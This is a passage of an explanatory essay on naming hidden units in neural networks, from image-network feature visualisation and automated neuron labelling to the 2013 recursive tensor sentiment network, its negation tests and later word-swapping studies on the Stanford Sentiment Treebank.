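# What hidden units represent in recursive sentiment networks, and why language makes the question hard

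## What a hidden unit is, and how one is named in an image network

A recursive sentiment network is a program that processes a sentence along its parse tree (the diagram of which words group into which phrases) and grades every word, phrase and clause as positive or negative. To get from the words to the grades, it computes long lists of numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers; training adjusted the arithmetic until the grades were mostly right. Since 2013 researchers have tried to work out what single numbers in such lists represent, first in these networks and later in much larger language models. Many of their methods come from work on image networks, where the numbers are easier to interpret but researchers still misinterpret them fairly often.

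A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and turns it into a new list h = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets W and b. One position in the list h is a *unit* (many papers call it a neuron), and the value at that position for a given input is the unit's *activation*. A unit is "hidden" if it sits between the input and the output. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count 768 units in the output of a single layer of BERT base, a widely used language model, so inspecting them one by one would take a person a long time. Some authors use the term more broadly. For Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a unit can be any single number computed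 from the input, including a fixed weighted combination of many neurons, usually called a *direction*.

An image is already stored as numbers, one or more per pixel. Words aren't, so a language network keeps a table with one list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Each list is called a *word vector*, and training usually adjusts it along with the network's other weights.

A recursive network merges two child vectors into a parent vector at each node of a parse tree, until one vector represents the whole sentence. It uses the same learned function, called the composition function, at every node. A recurrent network, which many papers also abbreviate as RNN, reads the words in order and updates one hidden state at each word.

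### What "represents" can mean

"This unit represents X" can mean that the unit's activation rises when X is in the input. It can also mean that someone could predict from the activation alone whether X is in the input. Or it can mean that the network uses the activation for X, so that altering the unit would change how the network handles X. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true while the other two are false.

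A unit that goes up by the same amount for every animal responds to dogs, but its value doesn't help predict which pictures in a set of animal photographs show a dog. If the later layers use it as a sign of "some animal", they aren't using it to identify dogs either.

A unit that responds to water will predict flamingos very well in a photo collection where every flamingo stands in a lake and almost nothing else does. But the unit doesn't respond to a flamingo on a lawn, and the network may use it only to tell boats from cars. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings as its example of bare information, since they covary with the tree's age whether or not any system reads them. On that paper's account, a state counts as a representation only if the system's own operations are sensitive to what the state is about.

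A network can also use a unit to detect dogs when that unit, on its own, doesn't respond to dogs. Suppose units A and B each take the value 0 or 1, and the network answers "dog" exactly when they are equal. Half of the photographs show dogs, each unit is on for half of the dogs and half of everything else, and the network is always right. Knowing A then leaves the chance of a dog at 50%, but fixing A at 0 makes the network right only half of the time. The example is artificial, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports finding image circuits that compute XOR, the opposite of this rule, over recognisable visual features.

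Trained networks show a milder version of the split. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the units of a multilingual BERT by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense, in nine languages. They then altered the top-ranked units and measured whether the model's word predictions changed with respect to that attribute. Two of the rankings came from trained classifiers, and a third compared average activations across the values of the attribute. The third ranking did not excel at predicting the attribute, but the model used its top units more than those the classifiers ranked highest, so the information that units encoded overlapped only partly with the information the model used.

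Neuroscientists call a model that predicts the response from the features an encoding model, and one that predicts the features from the response a decoding model. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these terms to artificial networks. A decoder that works shows that a brain region contains the information. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns against concluding more than that, since a model can explain a significant share of the variance and still reveal little about the computation.

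Philosophers sometimes also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a proposal by Harding that includes this condition, along with a requirement that the system use the information for its task. The paper rejects the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The dispute matters in practice when a "cat" unit activates for a fox, because either the unit or its name could be wrong. The activation alone can't settle which, so deciding requires some account of what the later layers do with it.

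### From top activators to a tested name

To name a unit, a researcher usually starts by running a large collection of images through the network, recording the unit's activation on each, and looking at the images with the highest values, the unit's *top activators*. If they all show dog heads, "dog head" becomes the working name. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) called this unsatisfying because it is not obvious how many images to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image caused the activation.

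So they built an image from scratch instead. In symbols, they looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation on image x and ρ fixes the overall strength of the image, so that the search can't win by turning up the contrast for ever. The search begins with random pixels. The computer works out the derivative of the activation with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to strength ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising. This is gradient ascent, and the general approach now goes by the name *feature visualisation*. Erhan and colleagues tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images, with nine random starts per unit. Most starts ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees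 it. When they fed each unit's pattern to the other units as well, it mostly excited the unit it came from.

Synthesis helps separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. If every dog among the top activators wears a collar, sorting doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the collar, whereas a feature enters a synthesised image because it raised the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives an example of the two methods correcting each other. For one unit, a single synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images that had to differ from one another, and some had no eyes, so fur texture seemed a better name. The real photographs supported this name, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

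All of this depends on pixel values being continuous. A researcher can brighten a pixel by one percent, use the derivative to predict whether that will excite the unit more, and still have a viewable picture. Without constraints, however, gradient ascent on pixels tends to produce unrecognisable high-frequency noise that excites the unit. Researchers therefore blur the image, jitter it between steps, or keep it close to a learned model of natural images. The last option gives the most realistic pictures but, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges, makes it hard to know what came from the network and what came from the constraint. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found that current methods often produce unrecognisable images, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the concern that hand-made constraints introduce their own biases.

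At this stage a name is only a guess, which has to be tested on images that played no part in suggesting it, or by intervening in the network. The most thorough example is probably the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These units respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. To test what the units respond to, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and checked that the units reacted only near the expected angle. They also rotated real photographs and watched one unit fade while the unit for the next orientation took over. To see how the network uses the units, they followed the connections forward to later units for circles and spirals, which take the curve detectors as input as expected. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their account of how the detector works, and got a close imitation of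 the original. They still allow that some rare second kind of image might excite these units.

Researchers examine few units this thoroughly. For most, they look only at the images that activate the unit most strongly and perhaps at a synthesised image, which Olah and colleagues already consider quite strong evidence.

### The unit for cats and cars

Knowing that a unit responds to something isn't always enough to tell what a high activation means. In InceptionV1, unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues, who call such a unit *polysemantic*, looked for something subtle that cats and cars have in common and found nothing. The synthesised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. The unit does respond to cat faces, but a high activation doesn't establish whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.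 A researcher who looked at only one synthesised image could easily have missed the cars.

Olah and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation, in which the network spreads a feature over many units, presumably to fit in more features than it has units. If so, single units may be the wrong place to look for meanings. *Feature Visualization* partly supports this, since it found that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single units did. So units are somewhat special, but not enough to expect each one to have a name.

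### How good the automatic names are

Nobody can do this by hand for every unit of a large network, so researchers have automated it, and the tools lean on top activators much as people do. Describe-and-Dissect, the tool that Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, works like this:

1. It collects the images, and crops of images, on which the unit's activation is highest.
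2. A captioning model describes each one, and a language model boils the captions down to five candidate names.
3. An image generator draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the tool runs them through the network.
4. The winning name is the one whose pictures rank highest by activation, weighted by how closely they resemble the original top activators.

The new pictures are a real test because they can expose a coincidence in the photo collection. But the candidates all come from the top of the range.

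Scoring has had the same bias. In the common method, people look at a unit's top activators and judge whether the name fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active only on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Share of active pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that are active | Overlap of the two sets |
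|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at top activators is the same as using only the left-hand column of scores, which they call recall, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". They also tested 18 scoring methods by deleting half of a name's correct labels, or adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score dropped as it should. Five passed, including plain correlation.

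The names do poorly under a score that passes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to mark which pictures fit a name. They chose the pictures to estimate the correlation between name and activation over all activations, high and low. They compared five tools on 100 units in each of two image classifiers. The average correlation ran from 0.12 for the weakest tool to 0.19 for the best, and a correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variance. Some of the shortfall is noise, since workers mislabelled about 13% of the pictures in a pilot. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because the best one-concept names reached only 0.24 and 0.30 when a model replaced the workers as judge. The best tool was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Tools built on large language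 models did no better than simpler ones, which they attribute partly to names so specific that they miss the weaker activations.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of naming visual units in a model that handles both pictures and text. Names drawn from a unit's top-activating samples scored 0.160, and names drawn from random samples scored 0.140. But the test samples also came from the unit's top 20, which favoured the names drawn from top samples.

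Newer tools have improved on this by some measures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a name, generates pictures of it, measures the unit's activation, and has the model propose again, for ten rounds. In one case the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The resulting names reach an average AUC of 0.95, which means roughly that a generated picture of the named thing excites the unit more than a control picture does 95 times in 100. However, AUC is among the scores that failed the label tests. LINE's average correlations between activation and how well each picture matches the name are only about 0.03 to 0.08, though this was still the best overall result among the tools compared. (These figures don't rank LINE below the earlier tools, because the matching score differs from the crowd workers' yes-or-no answers.) Current tools are therefore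 good at finding something that excites a unit in an image network but poor at describing what the unit does on ordinary pictures.

Sentences make hidden units harder to name in three ways. First, Sajjad and colleagues note that gradient ascent does not directly apply to words, because they are discrete. Second, a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Third, a name based on the sentences that activate a unit most can describe those sentences but few others.

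## The 2013 recursive sentiment network: what could be read from it and what could not

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known recursive sentiment network, which comes from Stanford, and a new collection of labelled sentences. Later studies reused both. Two short equations describe the whole network, so it is a good example of how someone could misname a hidden unit in a sentence model.

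### A label on every phrase

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank began as 10,662 snippets from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, half favourable and half unfavourable. After some cleaning, a parsing program split the snippets into 11,855 sentences and produced a tree for each. The nodes of these trees cover 215,154 different words, phrases and sentences.

Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order and without the surrounding sentence, so the rest of the sentence couldn't influence the rating. Few raters used the extremes or stopped between the marks, and Socher and colleagues merged the positions into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive.

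The ratings record how a reader interprets the words, which isn't always what the reviewer meant. In the supplement, Socher and colleagues cite a critic who found a film empty and unsatisfying and compared it to a Communion wafer without the wine. The full review gave the film three stars out of five, so Rotten Tomatoes had classified the snippet as favourable.

Earlier collections had one label per sentence or review, so a network trained on them got no direct information about the phrases within a sentence. When Socher and colleagues trained their network on sentence labels alone, it correctly classified 79.8% of sentences as positive or negative. With phrase labels it reached 85.4%, and an older, simpler recursive network improved from 78.2% to 82.4%. The phrase labels therefore added 5.6 points to the new network's score, more than its 3.0-point lead over the older network when both were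 trained with them.

### How two vectors become one

Socher and colleagues call their model the Recursive Neural Tensor Network. Let l and r be the vectors of the left and right child, with d numbers each, and write [l;r] for the list of 2d numbers that results from putting one after the other. The parent's vector is

p = tanh([l;r]ᵀ V [l;r] + W[l;r])

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and the network applies it to each position separately. W is a table of weights, with d rows and 2d columns, that gives each unit of the parent a weighted sum of the children's units.

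V is the tensor, a stack of d square tables called slices, each with 2d rows and 2d columns. Slice number i contributes to unit i of the parent and to no other unit. It contains a weight for every pair of child units, and the network multiplies the two units of each pair, multiplies the result by the weight, and adds everything up. For a single unit, with x short for [l;r], the rule is

pᵢ = tanh(Σⱼₖ V[i]ⱼₖ xⱼxₖ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

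The same V and W serve at every node. To grade a node, the network computes

y = softmax(Wₛp)

Wₛ has one row of d weights for each of the five classes, so Wₛp is a list of five scores. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

The word vectors start as random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Training then adjusts them, along with V, W and Wₛ, to reduce the grading error at all nodes at once. The network has no dictionary and no grammar beyond the shape of the tree, so anything it learns about "not" comes from the ratings of phrases that contain "not".

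The network is very small by current standards. Socher and colleagues got the best results with 25 to 35 units, and the training command that Stanford released uses 25. At that size, V has 62,500 weights, W has 1,250 and Wₛ has 125.

Without V, the equation is the same as the older recursive network's. In that network, "not" can only add a fixed amount to whatever follows it, before tanh is applied. Another predecessor, the matrix-vector network, gave every word a matrix as well as a vector. To combine two words, it multiplied each word's vector by the other's matrix, so the matrix for "not" could store how "not" changes its neighbours. But with a matrix for every word, the number of parameters grows with the vocabulary.

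The tensor network uses one composition function for all words, so the difference between how "not" and "very" act must be in the units of their word vectors. Some units may therefore control how a word affects the word next to it and carry no information about whether the word itself is positive or negative.

### An invented network with two units

The following network is made up, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It has two units, and the parent's values are

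p₁ = tanh(l₁ + r₁ − 2·l₂·r₁ − 0.6·l₂)

p₂ = 0

This is the tensor network's equation with most weights set to zero. The first slice of V has one nonzero entry, the −2, and the second slice is all zeros. The vocabulary has four words: good = (0.8, 0), bad = (−0.8, 0), not = (0, 1) and very = (0, −0.5).

For "not good", the sum inside tanh is 0 + 0.8 − 2·1·0.8 − 0.6·1 = −1.4, and tanh(−1.4) is about −0.89. For "not very good", the network first merges "very" and "good" into (0.96, 0), then merges "not" with the result.

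| Phrase | Sum inside tanh | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| not good | −1.40 | −0.89 |
| not bad | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| very good | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| not very good | −1.56 | −0.91 |

Unit 1 is easy to name because it is high for praise and low for criticism at every node. This depends on the product of l₂ and r₁. Without it, the unit would be 0.20 for "not good" and −0.89 for "not bad", the reverse of the correct order.

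Suppose a researcher wants to name unit 2 and lists its top activators. "Not" comes first, with a value of 1. In a larger vocabulary, "never" and "n't" would probably rank just below it. The obvious name is "negation", which would fit everything at the top of the list.

The lowest value belongs to "very", however, which isn't the opposite of a negation in any ordinary sense. The equation explains why the two words share a unit. For a left child with no sentiment of its own (l₁ = 0), it becomes

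p₁ = tanh((1 − 2·l₂)·r₁ − 0.6·l₂)

Unit 2 sets the multiplier that a word applies to the sentiment of the phrase on its right. The multiplier is −1 for "not", 2 for "very", and 1 for any word whose unit 2 is zero. A word whose unit 2 is 0.5 would have a multiplier of zero and remove the sentiment to its right. Unit 2 is therefore better described as rescaling the phrase to the word's right, with negation at one end of the scale.

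The label "negation" correctly describes unit 2's top activators but leads to wrong expectations about the rest. Setting unit 2 of "very" to zero would lower the value of "very good" from 0.96 to 0.66, a dependence that someone relying on the label wouldn't expect.

The description also holds only for a left child, because r₂ doesn't appear in the equation. Trees in the treebank often join "is" and "n't" first and then attach the pair to the phrase that follows. In the invented network, "n't" would then be a right child, the vector for "is n't" would have a zero in unit 2, and the negation would be lost. A real network has to pass the negation up through the vector for "is n't", possibly in different units from those in the vector for "n't".

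### What Socher and colleagues tested

"Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank" compares the network with several others on sentences it hadn't seen, and tests how it handles negation and sentences of the form "X but Y". All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sentences, two classes | Sentences, five classes | Negated positives reversed | Negated negatives raised | "X but Y" correct |
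|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on words and word pairs | 83.1 | 41.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 27 |
| Average of word vectors | 80.1 | 32.7 | – | – | – |
| Standard recursive network | 82.4 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 45.5 | 36 |
| Matrix-vector network | 82.9 | 44.4 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 37 |
| Tensor network | 85.4 | 45.7 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 41 |

The two-class figures leave out neutral sentences, about a fifth of the test set. The model that averages word vectors ignores word order, yet it still classifies 80.1% of the remaining sentences correctly. Most reviews evidently contain enough positive or negative words to reveal the sentiment. The network's 85.4% accuracy therefore can't establish that it handles negation properly, which is why the special tests are needed.

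To test negation of positive sentences, Socher and colleagues wrote negated versions of 21 positive sentences and counted how often the network's grade switched from positive to negative. The tensor network's grade switched for 15 of the 21 (the 71.4% in the table), and the matrix-vector network's switched for 11. With so few sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the tensor network's true rate runs from roughly 50% to 86%.

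The examples in the supplement raise another doubt, because the negated versions often differ by more than a negation. "A pretty amazing accomplishment" becomes "a failed accomplishment", and "compelling" becomes "uncompelling". A network could get such pairs right just by learning that "failed" has negative sentiment. Other pairs are cleaner, such as the one that changes "the most compelling" to "the least compelling". The sentences also came from the development set, the data that Socher and colleagues had used to choose settings such as the vector size.

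Negated negatives need a different standard, because "The movie was not terrible" makes the film sound better than terrible but not good. Socher and colleagues therefore counted a case as correct if the network shifted any probability away from the negative classes. The tensor network did this in 81.8% of cases. Its average shift was 0.35, while the other models' average shifts were at most 0.01 in either direction. This gap is much clearer than any in the accuracy columns, and is probably the best evidence that multiplying the children's units helped.

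This test set is tiny, and its exact size is unclear. The supplement gives 21 negative sentences, but no whole number out of 21 comes to 81.8%. That score fits 9 out of 11 or 18 out of 22, and the other models' scores also fit those totals.

The "X but Y" test used 131 cases in which the two halves differ in sentiment. The network had to grade both halves correctly, as well as the node that joins "but" to the second half. It succeeded in 41% of cases, about five percentage points more than the matrix-vector network. Stanford's project web page, *Deeply Moving*, nevertheless describes the network as the only model that accurately captures the effect of such conjunctions. The abstract of the published paper makes this claim only for negation. Christopher Manning, a co-author of the paper, later reported 72% for "X but Y" in lecture slides (Manning, in *Tree Recursive Neural Networks, Constituency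 Parsing, and Sentiment*). The slides don't give the scoring rule, but it must have been more lenient.

### A larger test of negation

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) tested the tensor network on far more examples. They collected 2,261 instances of a negation word combined with a phrase from the treebank, trained on 1,845 and tested on 416. The task was to predict the human rating of each negated phrase on a scale from 0 to 1.

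The network's average error was 0.110, compared with 0.148 for a rule that flips the sentiment. The best of the simple rules tested had an error of 0.139. It shifted the rating by a fixed amount that depended on the negation word and on whether the phrase was positive or negative. These rules started from the human rating of the phrase, whereas the network had only the words. So the network had learned something about negation beyond flipping the sign.

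Part of the network's advantage may come from memorizing phrases, though. When Zhu and colleagues added a lookup of phrases that had already occurred in training to the best simple rule, the rule's error fell to 0.122, which closes more than half of the gap with the network. The network's errors also grew as the tree under the negated phrase got deeper.

Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the human ratings also bears on the invented unit 2. They found that negation words differ in strength. "Is never" moved ratings by 0.26 on average, and other negators moved them significantly less. "Barely", "unlikely" and "superficial" fell within the same range as the negators, so they concluded that the boundary between negating and merely weakening can be fuzzy. If so, a network trained on these ratings would fit them better with a unit for how much a word shifts its neighbour than with a unit for negation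 alone. The top activators of such a unit could still all be negators.

### Lists for the outputs, none for the hidden units

Socher and colleagues ran the network over the development set and published its top activators, the phrases with the highest values for "most positive" and "most negative". The single words include "engaging", "best" and "powerful" for positive and "bad", "dull" and "boring" for negative. The longer phrases include "a terrific American sports movie" and "a humorless, disjointed mess".

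Researchers use similar lists to name units in image networks, but the values in these lists belong to the output classes. The names of those classes were fixed before training began, because training compares the "very positive" output with the human label "very positive". A list full of praise therefore confirms that the network learned its task. A list of insults would have meant that the network was bad at grading, not that the class needed a new name.

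Hidden units have no such label to compare them with, and neither the paper nor the supplement names any hidden unit or lists the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The classifier connects the hidden units to the five names only loosely. Adding the same amount to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a node's grade depends on at most four independent weighted sums of its 25 units. The vector therefore has at least 21 dimensions along which a change doesn't affect the node's own grade. Such a change can affect only grades further up the tree, because the node's vector helps to determine its parent's. For example, if the classifier gives the invented unit 2 no weight, that unit has no effect on the grade of "not" but a large effect on the grade of "not good". At the top node, which has no parent, it would not affect any grade.

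### Does each slice capture a type of composition?

Socher and colleagues come closest to interpreting the inside of the network when they remark that, "intuitively", each slice of the tensor can be read as "capturing a specific type of composition". Since slice i feeds only unit i of the parent, this would mean that each unit holds the result of one kind of combination, such as negating or intensifying.

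They don't test this. The paper has no analysis of individual slices, and neither does the supplement, which covers the annotation, the effect of phrase labels, the negation sentences and longer lists of top phrases. *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* repeats the idea in 2026, in the caption of a diagram. (*Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the recursive network, despite the word "Recurrent" in its title.)

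The equation gives some reason to doubt that slices specialise. All slices act at every node, and the network has no mechanism for choosing a "negation slice" when it processes "not". A single slice can also hold several types of composition. In the invented network, the −2 entry in the first slice produces both the reversal in "not good" and the strengthening in "very good". Training could still produce specialised slices. One way to test for them would be to set a slice to zero and check whether the network got worse at, say, negation and nothing else.

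Dong, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Multi-Compositionality for Recursive Neural Models with Applications to Sentiment Analysis*, came closer to a test, using a different design. They gave the network 15 composition functions. At each node, it uses the two child vectors to compute a probability for each function, then blends the 15 results using those probabilities as weights. Every merge therefore has its own list of 15 probabilities, so they could take one merge and search for others with a similar list.

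The nearest merges to "really bad" included "very bad", "extremely bad" and "all that bad". Those nearest to "isn't necessarily bad" included "isn't painfully bad", "not too slow" and "have otherwise been bland". Those nearest to a phrase with two adjectives joined by "and" included other such pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that their network learned to distinguish types of composition.

The examples suggest this, but there are only four of them, and similar words could explain much of the pattern. The network computes the probabilities from the child vectors, and "very" and "extremely" presumably have similar vectors. For "great Broadway play", four of the five nearest merges begin with the word "great". "Have otherwise been bland" is more interesting, because it shares no words with its query. The examples also don't show which type of composition any one function handles, since the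 comparison uses all 15 probabilities together. When Dong and colleagues forced the network to pick a single function for each merge, its two-class accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 88.5% for the best blend. If each function had handled one type of composition, picking one should have reduced accuracy less.

### The same unit at words, phrases and sentences

In an image classifier, each unit belongs to one layer, and every image passes through that layer in the same way. A recursive network instead uses the same d units at every node of the tree. If each merge joins two children, a 20-word sentence has 39 nodes, so each unit takes 39 values. A researcher has to decide which of these values to include before looking for the inputs that activate a unit most.

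The choice of nodes matters because a unit's value arises differently at words and phrases. At a word, the value comes from the table of word vectors and is the same wherever the word occurs. At a phrase, the composition function computes it. The network can then use the value to grade the node and to help compute the parent's vector, with the node as either the left or the right child. V and W have separate weights for left and right children, so the value's effects in the two positions may have little in common.

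Unit 2 of the invented network looks like a negation unit if the researcher sorts only words, but appears to do nothing if they sort only phrases, because it is zero for every phrase. A list that mixes all nodes could put a word, half a clause and a whole review next to each other, even though they may share only a high value. A researcher who names a unit in a recursive network should therefore state which kind of node the name applies to, and test it separately on words and phrases.

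### Long phrases and strong feelings

Phrase length causes a second difficulty. Socher and colleagues noticed that most of the shorter phrases in the treebank are neutral and that stronger sentiment often builds up in longer ones. A short phrase may be just "the newspaper", while a whole sentence from a review usually expresses an opinion.

A unit that rises a little with every merge, whatever the words are, would be most active for long phrases and full sentences, many of them emphatic. A researcher who read a list of these would probably name the unit "strong sentiment", and the name would predict the human ratings to some extent, although the unit only tracks length. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a unit tracks length when it doesn't. In the invented network, unit 1 is 0.80 for "good", 0.96 for "very good" and 0.98 for "very very good", so it rises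 with the number of words in these phrases even though it isn't counting them.

A much later design provides direct evidence that a recursive network's vectors can carry sentence length. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the length of a sentence from the vector at the top of the tree. It was right 94% to 96% of the time, depending on which word vectors the network started from, compared with 59% for a plain average of one of those sets, GloVe. The norm of the network's vectors, meaning their overall size, rose slightly over the first few merges and then levelled off. This network had to reproduce the text of each phrase, which favours vectors that encode length. The 2013 network did not have that task, so the result doesn't show that its vectors also carried length.

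Comparing phrases with the same number of words solves this problem. Socher and colleagues did this for the output classes, listing phrases of one, two, three, five and eight words separately, and the same method would work for a hidden unit. If the supposed sentiment unit still separates emphatic five-word phrases from bland ones, length can't be the explanation.

### What became of recursive networks

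Other designs soon overtook the tensor network on its own treebank. Manning's slides give these results:

| Model | Five classes (%) | Two classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor network (2013) | 45.7 | 85.4 |
| Paragraph vectors (2014) | 48.7 | 87.8 |
| Deep recursive network (2014) | 49.8 | 86.6 |
| LSTM, reading words in order | 46.4 | 84.9 |
| Tree-LSTM (2015) | 50.9 | 88.0 |

The deep recursive network, which stacks several layers at each node, was also examined by swapping words. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which are extra units that control how much of the old state to keep. A Tree-LSTM applies the same idea to a parse tree, and it was the best of the five networks. But the ordinary LSTM, which uses no tree, came within half a point of the tensor network on two-class sentiment and beat it on five-class sentiment. Paragraph vectors, which also use no tree, did better than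 both.

Manning points out that a recurrent network, unlike a recursive one, needs no parse tree, but it has no separate vector for a phrase in the middle of a sentence because its state there also reflects all the earlier words. Its final state also often depends too much on the last few words.

Small gaps in these rankings are somewhat suspect. Dong and colleagues tried a version that gives their 15 functions equal weight at every node. Without a tensor, this version is mathematically a standard recursive network, because an average of 15 weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Yet it scored 84.9% on two classes, while the standard network scored 82.4% in 2013. The 2.5-point difference must come from training details such as vector size, and it is nearly as large as the tensor network's 3.0-point advantage over the standard network.

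Recursive networks still exist, but now mostly build on other models. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher take word vectors from GloVe, RoBERTa or Llama (the last two are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models) and combine them along a parse tree. They run two recursive networks side by side. One tracks grammar, and its output rescales the composition function of the other, which tracks meaning. Because "not good" and "the film" differ in grammar, they can go through different functions. This is close to what Socher and colleagues had hoped to see in the slices.

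They also tested whether the composition depends on the grammar. For each of 2,162 phrases, they added random noise to the grammar vector 10,000 times and measured how far the meaning vector moved. On average, it moved farther than the typical distance of those phrases' vectors from their common centre, so the grammar does affect the composition. But the noise may well have been large enough to produce grammar vectors that no real phrase has, in which case the test doesn't establish that noun phrases and verb phrases get usefully different treatment.

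On seven tests of linguistic information, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, the recursive vectors did better on average than those of several well-known sentence encoders. On an eighth test, identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, they scored between 25% and 44%, while a plain average of GloVe vectors scored 87%. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat this test as an outlier and leave it out of the average. The network still depends on a good parse, and it performed poorly on two further tests in which half the sentences were not fluent English. All these tests use the whole vector, and nobody has yet proposed names for any of its 1,088 units.

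## Swapping words, plotting units and erasing them on movie-review sentences

A unit's response to "great" may change completely when "not" comes before it, so a name that fits the unit's response to single words can fail on phrases. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published three studies of such context effects in networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the labelled film-review phrases that Socher and colleagues collected for their tensor network. They swapped words, plotted the values of units, and deleted words or single numbers to see what changed, but only some of these experiments provide evidence about individual units.

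### Swapping one word in a tree

İrsoy and Cardie (2014), in *Deep Recursive Neural Networks for Compositionality in Language*, stacked several recursive networks on top of one another. At each node of the parse tree, layer i computes

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(L⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾(left child) + R⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁾(right child) + A⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

where L, R and A are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. So a layer combines its own vectors for the two children with the vector that the layer below has computed for the same node. The classifier reads only the top layer.

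To see how far the influence of one word reaches, they took the sentence "Roger Dodger is one of the best variations on this theme" and replaced "best" with "coolest", "good", "average", "bad" or "worst". A node's vector depends only on the words beneath it, so a swap affects nothing but the eight nodes on the path from the word to the top of the tree. At each of these nodes, and in each layer of a three-layer network, they added up the absolute changes of all units:

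distance = Σⱼ |hⱼ(with "best") − hⱼ(with the new word)|

They had considered adding random noise to the word vector instead, as one might with the pixels of an image. But a lot of noise could produce a vector that doesn't resemble any meaningful word, and the network's response to it might reveal little about how it handles language. Real words avoid this problem, but two words usually differ in several ways at once.

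In layer 1, the distances for "good" and "bad" are almost the same all the way up the tree. İrsoy and Cardie suggest that this layer may not yet have enough information to decide the sentiment. The measurement doesn't quite support this, because both distances are measured from "best". Suppose a layer has two units, with values (2, 2) for "best", (1, 2) for "good" and (2, 1) for "bad". "Good" and "bad" are then both at distance 1 from "best", although the layer separates them. The distance between the "good" and "bad" versions of the sentence would show whether layer 1 separates them too.

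In layer 2, "coolest" starts out close to "good", and "worst" close to "bad". Further up the tree, "coolest" groups with "worst", and "good" with "bad". İrsoy and Cardie conclude that layer 2 retains how intense the sentiment is but not whether it is positive. But "coolest" and "worst" are also superlatives, like the original "best", while "good" and "bad" aren't, so a layer that encoded grammatical form would group the words the same way. Testing intense words that aren't superlatives, such as "superb" and "dreadful", could distinguish between the two explanations.

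Layer 3 is the most consistent, and the distinction between positive and negative words persists to the top of the tree, as one would expect of the layer that feeds the classifier. But all of these observations come from a single sentence, so the idea that the layers have different roles is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

### The nearest phrases to "not great"

İrsoy and Cardie also computed each layer's vector for every phrase in their data, then looked up which phrases had the vectors closest to that of a given phrase. These are the five nearest to "not great":

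| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| as great | nothing good | not very informative |
| a great | not compelling | not really funny |
| is great | only good | not quite satisfying |
| isn't it great | too great | thrashy fun |
| be great | completely numbing experience | fake fun |

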